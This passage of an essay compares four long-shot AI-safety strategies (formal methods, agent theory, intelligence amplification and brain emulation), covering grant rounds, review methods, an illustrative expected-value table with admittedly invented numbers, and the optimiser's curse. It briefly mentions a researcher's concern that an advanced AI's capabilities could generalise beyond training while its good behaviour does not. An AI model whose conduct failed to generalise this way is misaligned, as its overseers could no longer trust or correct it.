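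The amounts were also small compared with the rest of the round. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the $34.33 million went to work on AI. The agent-theory grants in the table come to about $1.5 million, or 4% of the total, and Ovelle's come to 2%. Most of the money went to policy, research on present AI systems, training programmes, public communication and biosecurity. The funders may still have thought highly of the long shots, since a few mathematicians can use only a limited amount of money.

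### Enhancement gets its own round

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund moved human enhancement out of the common pool. It planned a main round of $14–28 million, including the freedom and fairness tracks, and three smaller themed rounds. One of these, Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, has $2–4 million and its own recommenders, who see only applications to that theme. A team that also wants to apply to the main round has to submit a separate project.

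Formal methods and agent theory stay in the main round. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Liron Shapira, one of the round's recommenders, describes Tallinn's priorities. They include "guaranteed safe AI", the family of plans that includes Dalrymple's, along with hardware controls, speed limits on training and a global off switch. Shapira sums up the philosophy as throwing everything at the problem. A donor who thinks this way needs to know which projects of each kind are good, and has less need to rank the kinds against each other.

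With separate rounds, no recommender has to decide whether a dollar would do more for reprogenetics than for agent theory. The split is planned in advance, with one dollar budgeted for enhancement for every seven in the main round. These budgets are only estimates, and in 2025 the freedom track recommended about $14 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. Tallinn funds both rounds and could still compare them himself, but the 2026 grants will not allow even the rough comparison that the 2025 grants do.

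Separating the rounds makes sense because few people can judge both a theorem about agency and a method for sorting chromosomes, and Li's finding on grant reviewers suggests that specialists are worth having despite their biases. The fund also wanted to reach work that its earlier rounds had rarely supported. If all the projects competed in one pool, an unfamiliar biology project might lose just because the recommenders knew the mathematicians.

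The enhancement round could still compare amplification with brain emulation, but Benson-Tilsen, one of its recommenders, has told applicants that he favours reprogenetics. He thinks it is quite likely to work technically and is also justified as a way to prevent disease. He is "pretty skeptical" of emulation, partly because it is difficult but mainly because he considers it dangerous, and someone would have to change his mind about its safety before he supported such a project. He also said that he would set a high bar and probably not recommend a project without speaking to the applicant.

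A supporter of emulation might reasonably expect more skepticism than a geneticist would face. But Benson-Tilsen has at least published his preferences before the grant decisions, and he invites applications from people who disagree with him and can argue their case. He is one of several recommenders and doesn't have the final say over grants. His objection to emulation is also an argument about expected value, since a project that raises the risk should get no funding, however cheap it is. People with no stake in reprogenetics should judge whether he is right about the danger.

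The fund expects to announce the enhancement awards by the end of November 2026. If nearly all the money goes to reprogenetics, it will be hard to tell whether emulation was the weaker bet, had few applicants or was judged by sceptics. The number and size of the applications in each field would help to distinguish these explanations.

Another funding platform may soon let evaluators compare the bets together again. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes a system from Oliver Habryka that uses the S-process to coordinate many donors. Any individual, company or charity could apply to the first round, which should distribute about $20 million and is due to produce recommendations around 23 October 2026. Donors can bring their own evaluators, so an embryologist and an agent theorist could judge the same applications. The resulting curves would still have no units, but more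 people would have a say in the comparison.

### Reviews that do not use expected value

Researchers have also compared alignment plans without assigning a number to what each would achieve. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger assessed each proposal on four criteria: whether the goal used in training is a good one, whether the trained system adopts that goal, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the resulting system would be capable enough for them to want it. The first two criteria concern alignment, and the last two concern competitiveness.

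Hubinger's proposals all build on machine learning, so they include none of the four bets. His criteria would still be useful for formal methods, because Dalrymple thinks his own plan fails at the adoption step. They make little sense for amplification, which produces people instead of an AI system.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares judged other researchers' plans by whether they dealt with one problem. He expects an AI system's capabilities at some point to extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, while its good behaviour does not. In expected-value terms, a plan that fails this test has almost no chance of success, so it is a poor bet even if it needs few resources and has a brilliant team. The test can save a lot of calculation, but it depends completely on Soares being right about which part is hard, and it doesn't rank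 the plans that pass.

The yearly *Shallow review* of AI safety research, which began in 2023, instead covers many research agendas briefly. For each one, it describes how the work is supposed to help, who is doing it, roughly how many people work on it and what critics have said. It does not rank the agendas, but the staff counts are still useful because the benefit of adding one more person depends on how many are already there.

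A 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, produced a ranking by asking 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. These ratings roughly correspond to the two parts of an expected value, the value of success and its probability. The specialists also had less reason to favour one area than someone backing a particular bet would. But the survey covers only technical research on AI, so it leaves out amplification and emulation.

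Ratings also compress large differences. If people score importance and tractability from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, the best area can score at most 25 times as high as the worst. Long-shot bets could easily differ by more than that, and the scale has no negative scores for bets that raise the risk.

Other people compare the bets only by assigning them roles in a portfolio. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* called amplification a "secondary strategy" that might deserve some money as a hedge against uncertainty. Hedging is sensible, but this reasoning would justify giving amplification 1% of a budget as easily as 30%.

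### Which bets anyone has compared

The attempts that involve numbers or money cover the bets as follows:

| Attempt | Formal methods | Agent theory | Amplification | Brain emulation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's overview | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly gains in ability |
| The f × n rule | Possible | Possible | Worked example | Possible, if it doesn't hasten AGI | Points of risk for time gained |
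| Yudkowsky's market | Not by name | Not by name | Combined with emulation | Combined with amplification | Share of good outcomes |
| 2025 grant round | Perhaps one recipient | Yes | Indirectly | Apparently not | Dollars |
| 2026 enhancement round | No | No | Yes | Yes, if teams apply | Dollars |

Formal methods are the bet least compared with the others. ARIA, their main funder, has no reason to weigh a verified operating system against a plan to make future children more intelligent. Private donors might make that comparison, but they can see that the British government already funds formal methods, and they may prefer to fund bets that no government would.

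## A worked expected-value comparison of the four bets

One way to put all four bets on a common scale is to estimate how much an extra $10 million for each would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Four inputs give a figure for each bet:

value of $10 million = s × r × u × m

Here s is the chance that the science works, and r is the chance that, if it works, it is ready before AGI arrives. If it is ready, u is the chance that people use it and it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The product sru is the value of the whole programme, and m is the fraction of that value that the extra money adds.

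All the numbers in the following table are invented. An early AGI arrives in about ten years, and a late one arrives in about thirty because progress is slow or governments enforce a halt.

| Bet | Science works (s) | Ready if AGI is early / late (r) | Used and averts catastrophe (u) | Fraction the money adds (m) | Result, early AGI | Result, late AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 0.05 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 |
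| Amplification through biology | 0.5 | 0.01 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.0012 |
| Brain emulation | 0.2 | 0.02 / 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.000006 | 0.00009 |
| Agent theory | 0.03 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00015 | 0.00045 |

Amplification is the most likely of the four to work scientifically, since much of it extends existing laboratory techniques, but it has hardly any chance of being ready in ten years because the children would still be in school. Formal methods score low on the chance of being used, because every dangerous developer would have to adopt them. Ten million dollars would greatly increase funding for agent theory, where recipients in the 2025 grant round shared about $1.5 million, but it would cover very little of the cost of scanning a human brain.

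If AGI comes early, agent theory gives the largest reduction, 15 in 100,000, which is nearly four times the figure for formal methods. If AGI comes late, amplification gives the largest reduction, 120 in 100,000, and agent theory is second with 45.

The value of giving a programme more money can differ a lot from the value of the programme itself. If AGI arrives late, the emulation programme cuts the risk by 1.8 percentage points, twice as much as agent theory does. But an extra $10 million adds 1/200 of emulation's total reduction, compared with 1/20 of agent theory's, so emulation ranks last for extra funding. Two people who agree on every number could therefore choose different bets if one asks which programme is most likely to prevent a catastrophe and the other asks where to give.

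Using a fraction for m also assumes that each extra dollar brings its share of the benefit. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the usual ways of assessing charities rely on marginal reasoning that fails in many contexts. If a brain-scanning project needed a $50 million machine before it could learn anything, $10 million would achieve nothing unless other donors supplied the rest.

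### Averaging over early and late AGI

A donor does not know when AGI will arrive and has to average the two results. Let q be the probability that it comes early. In chances per 100,000, the two leading bets are then worth:

agent theory: 15q + 45(1 − q)

amplification: 3q + 120(1 − q)

These are equal when q is about 0.86. On these numbers, even someone who thinks early AGI is three times as likely as late AGI should choose amplification, because it gains far more if AGI is late than it loses if AGI is early. Benson-Tilsen thinks 80% is the highest reasonable confidence in AGI within fifteen years, and at that level amplification is still ahead by 26 to 21.

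Although the date of AGI reverses the ranking, a donor might gain little from learning it. If early and late AGI are equally likely, amplification is worth 61.5 on average. A donor who knew the date could switch to agent theory whenever AGI would come early, and would average 67.5, which is only 10% more. Near the break-even odds, the same knowledge would add more than 50%. Research into timelines is therefore most useful to donors who are already fairly sure that AGI will come early.

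### How secure the leads are

Suppose that each input is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning that the true figure is between a third and three times the estimate about two thirds of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the combined size of equal, independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so four of them together are √4 = 2 times as large as one. A single result is then uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9. Comparing two bets involves eight inputs, so the ratio between their results is uncertain by a factor of 3^√8, or about 22.

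Neither lead comes close to that. Agent theory leads by a factor of 3.75 if AGI is early, and amplification leads by a factor of 2.7 if it is late. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and nothing else is known about the bets, agent theory has about a 66% chance of being better than formal methods in the early case, and amplification has about a 62% chance of being better than agent theory in the late case. Each leader has roughly an even chance of being the best of all four, so a donor who relied on the calculation would choose wrongly about half the time, compared with three-quarters of the time for a donor who picked at random.

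The factor of 3 is an assumption, and it cannot hold for every input. Amplification's 0.5 for the science cannot be three times too low, because no probability exceeds 1. Some errors also cancel out. Amplification and emulation both rely on better minds solving alignment, so if 0.3 is too high for one, it is probably too high for the other. If those two inputs are wrong by exactly the same factor, the ratio between the two bets is uncertain by a factor of about 15 instead of 22.

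Changing one input can erase a lead. If AGI comes early, amplification would draw level with agent theory if amplification's chance of being ready were 5% instead of 1%, which a faster way of amplifying adults might achieve. If AGI comes late, agent theory would draw level with amplification if $10 million added 13% of the programme's value instead of 5%, which is plausible for a field this small.

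### The optimiser's curse

A donor who accepts the ranking should still expect less from the top-ranked bet than its estimate suggests, because overestimated bets are more likely to rank first. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It affects even unbiased estimates, so it would remain if nobody rationalised.

The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out, is short. Let V be a bet's estimated value and μ its true value. Compare the chosen bet, which has the highest estimate, with the bet that is truly best:

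V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

This holds because the chosen bet's estimate is at least as high as the truly best bet's, and its true value is no higher. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side is the donor's disappointment, so its average must be zero or more.

The curse is worst when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler found that the highest of four estimates is then 1.03 standard deviations too high on average. One standard deviation here is a factor of 9, so the top-ranked bet would typically look about ten times as valuable as it is. The lowest estimate would be about as much too low, so the top-ranked bet would typically look around 90 times as valuable as the bottom-ranked one. The widest gap in the table is only 25 times, so results like these could easily come from four equally good bets.

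Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse but do not remove it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. Choosing the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but that estimate is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high, a factor of about 3 on the scale used here. The original paper reported an average overestimate of only 0.22 standard deviations because of a simulation error.

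An inflated estimate does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman locates the curse in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, makes the same distinction, because someone who only wants to pick the best option cares about true outcomes, not about how accurately they were estimated. So a donor who has already decided to fund one of the four bets can ignore the curse, provided that all four estimates are equally reliable. But the curse matters to a donor choosing between the winning bet and a well-understood charity, because only the winning bet's estimate was selected for being the highest.

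Picking the option with the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 15 well-evidenced charitable programmes and 15 speculative ones. The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative ones were four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate. A commenter on the forum discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to the poor might go wrong in the same way.

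The four bets may differ like this too. Biologists can test much of the science behind amplification on cells and animals, but hardly any evidence bears on the 3% for agent theory. The estimate for agent theory should then be discounted more, which could erase its lead in the early case. But in titotal's simulation the true values of both kinds of programme varied equally, and titotal stresses that the discount depends on the size of the errors relative to that variation. If theories of agency range from worthless to decisive, while plans for amplification are all moderately useful, discounting agent theory more would be a mistake.

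### Bets that could do harm

A product of positive numbers is never negative, so the calculation so far could not find a bet harmful, however wrong its inputs. Possible harm needs its own term:

value of $10 million = (s × r × u − h) × m

Here h is how much the programme as a whole raises the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that emulation research has a 10% chance of producing a partly working emulation that hastens dangerous AI, and that such an emulation would raise the risk by 5 percentage points. Then h is 0.5 points. If AGI arrives late, the programme's benefit is 1.8 points, so it is still worth funding. If AGI arrives early, the benefit is 0.12 points, so a donor who gave the programme $10 million would increase the risk.

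This version assumes that extra money increases the harm and the benefit by the same proportion, which probably overstates the case for emulation. Partial results come before complete ones, so the next $10 million might bring the dangerous stage closer without bringing the useful one much closer.

The other bets need a harm term as well. Some of the cleverer people might build AGI sooner, developers might use a theory of agency to make AI systems more capable before anyone can make them safe, and a proof based on a mistaken world model might persuade a government to allow a system it would otherwise have banned. These harms could matter even if they are unlikely. If AGI arrives early, the whole formal-methods programme cuts the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, so a 2% chance of raising it by ten points would cancel the benefit.

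### Whether rough numbers are worth having

Critics of this kind of calculation object that it makes guesses look like measurements. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues against ranking options by formulas whose inputs are mostly guesses, because such a ranking ignores how reliable each estimate is. It would put a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He thinks estimates must be corrected for their reliability, but that people can rarely do this properly with an explicit formula.

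He illustrates this with extravagant claims. Suppose that the values of a person's possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that one action is worth X, and the error in the claim also has a standard deviation of X. The best estimate of the action's value is then:

X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 only about 0.01. So if a backer's only argument for a bet is its enormous stakes, claiming even larger stakes makes the bet less attractive. But this result assumes that the values of actions follow a bell curve on the ordinary scale, where one action is almost never a hundred times better than another good one. If they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the error is the same factor for every claim, a larger claim still raises the estimate, though less than proportionally. People who disagree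 about long shots may be disagreeing about which curve describes the world.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, goes further and denies that ignorance can always be expressed as a probability. For example, the analyst first put the chance of seeing whole brain emulation in their lifetime at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. If every input to this comparison were uncertain by a factor of 10, the ratio between two bets would be uncertain by a factor of nearly 700, and agent theory's chance of being better than formal methods in the early case would fall from 66% to 58%.

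Those guesses about emulation differ a hundredfold, but they don't change where a donor should give. With late AGI, the table implies a 6% chance that emulation works and is ready in time, and emulation already ranks last. Replacing the 6% with 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 leaves it there. Because $10 million adds so little to emulation, that chance would have to exceed 80% for emulation to overtake amplification. A supporter who wants to change the ranking should therefore spend less time arguing about dates and look for a cheap experiment that would speed up the whole field.

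Scott Alexander defended using made-up numbers in a 2013 post on Slate Star Codex, arguing that unaided intuition often does worse. Given the facts about a positive mammogram, most doctors put the chance of cancer at around 80%, when the right answer was 7.8%. A doctor who guessed how common the disease was but did the arithmetic properly could easily get closer. One reader replied that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to test how much the conclusion changes with them. Another thought that multiplying ten or twenty guesses might give a worse answer than a direct hunch.

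Arithmetic is more reliable in the mammogram example than for the four bets, because doctors know the right formula and can check the answer. For long-shot bets, the formula is uncertain as well as the inputs. Coverage Critic recommends looking at an opportunity through several models, and the f × n rule is a second model for amplification. If a billion dollars would bring amplification forward by ten years, the rule gives $10 million a value of about 5 in 100,000, after the corrections applied earlier. The four inputs give a value of 61.5 in 100,000 at even odds of early and late AGI, about twelve times as much.

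The critics are right that nobody should give to agent theory just because one invented total is 15 and another is 4. But two pessimists who fill in the table separately can find out that they agree about the biology and disagree about, say, whether developers would use a finished theory. They can then look for evidence on that question.

### A fairer comparison

A better exercise would replace the invented numbers with estimates from people who each know about one input and have little to gain from a bet's total expected value. Embryologists and geneticists would estimate only the technical input for amplification, neuroscientists for emulation, and verification engineers for formal methods. Each group would give the chance that the science works and a range of dates by which it could be ready.

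Forecasters with no stake in any bet would supply one set of probabilities for when AGI will arrive. An analyst could then compare that forecast with the specialists' estimates of when each of the four bets will be ready, and work out each bet's chance of being ready before AGI arrives. Using the same forecast for every bet would stop backers of slow bets from assuming a late AGI while backers of fast bets assume an early one.

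Other outsiders would estimate the rest. People who have worked in AI companies and governments could judge whether developers would use a new method. Grant-makers could use each field's budget and staff numbers to estimate what fraction $10 million adds. Critics of each bet should estimate the harm, because its backers have the least reason to look for it. Nobody is well qualified to say whether much cleverer people would solve alignment, so the organisers could use one figure for both amplification and emulation, and try several values to see whether the ranking changes.

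Everyone would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. For amplification, "the science works" might mean reaching Benson-Tilsen's target for intelligence or the lower one that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The science is more likely to reach the lower target, but the resulting people would be less likely to be able to solve alignment. If the specialists assumed the lower target and the outsiders assumed the higher one, the product of their estimates would be too large.

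The organisers should keep the totals hidden until all the inputs are in, so that nobody can adjust an input to raise a favourite bet's total. They should also ask two separate panels to estimate each input. The differences between the panels would help replace the assumed factor of 3 with a measured one. One obstacle that titotal lists to correcting for the optimiser's curse is that nobody can observe the errors directly. A second panel would reveal some of them, but not the mistakes that both panels share, which is a reason to recruit the panels from different countries and schools of thought.

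The published figure for each bet should be its general value, with personal fit in a separate column or left to each reader's own calculation. If the estimators raised a figure because they knew of a brilliant team, a member of that team who multiplied it by their own fit would count the same talent twice.

Agent theory would be the hardest bet to assess this way, because most people who understand it either work on it or have left it disappointed. The organisers could pay mathematicians from other fields to study it for a few months, or ask one theorist who stayed and one who left to each write down which result, if proved, would change their estimate.
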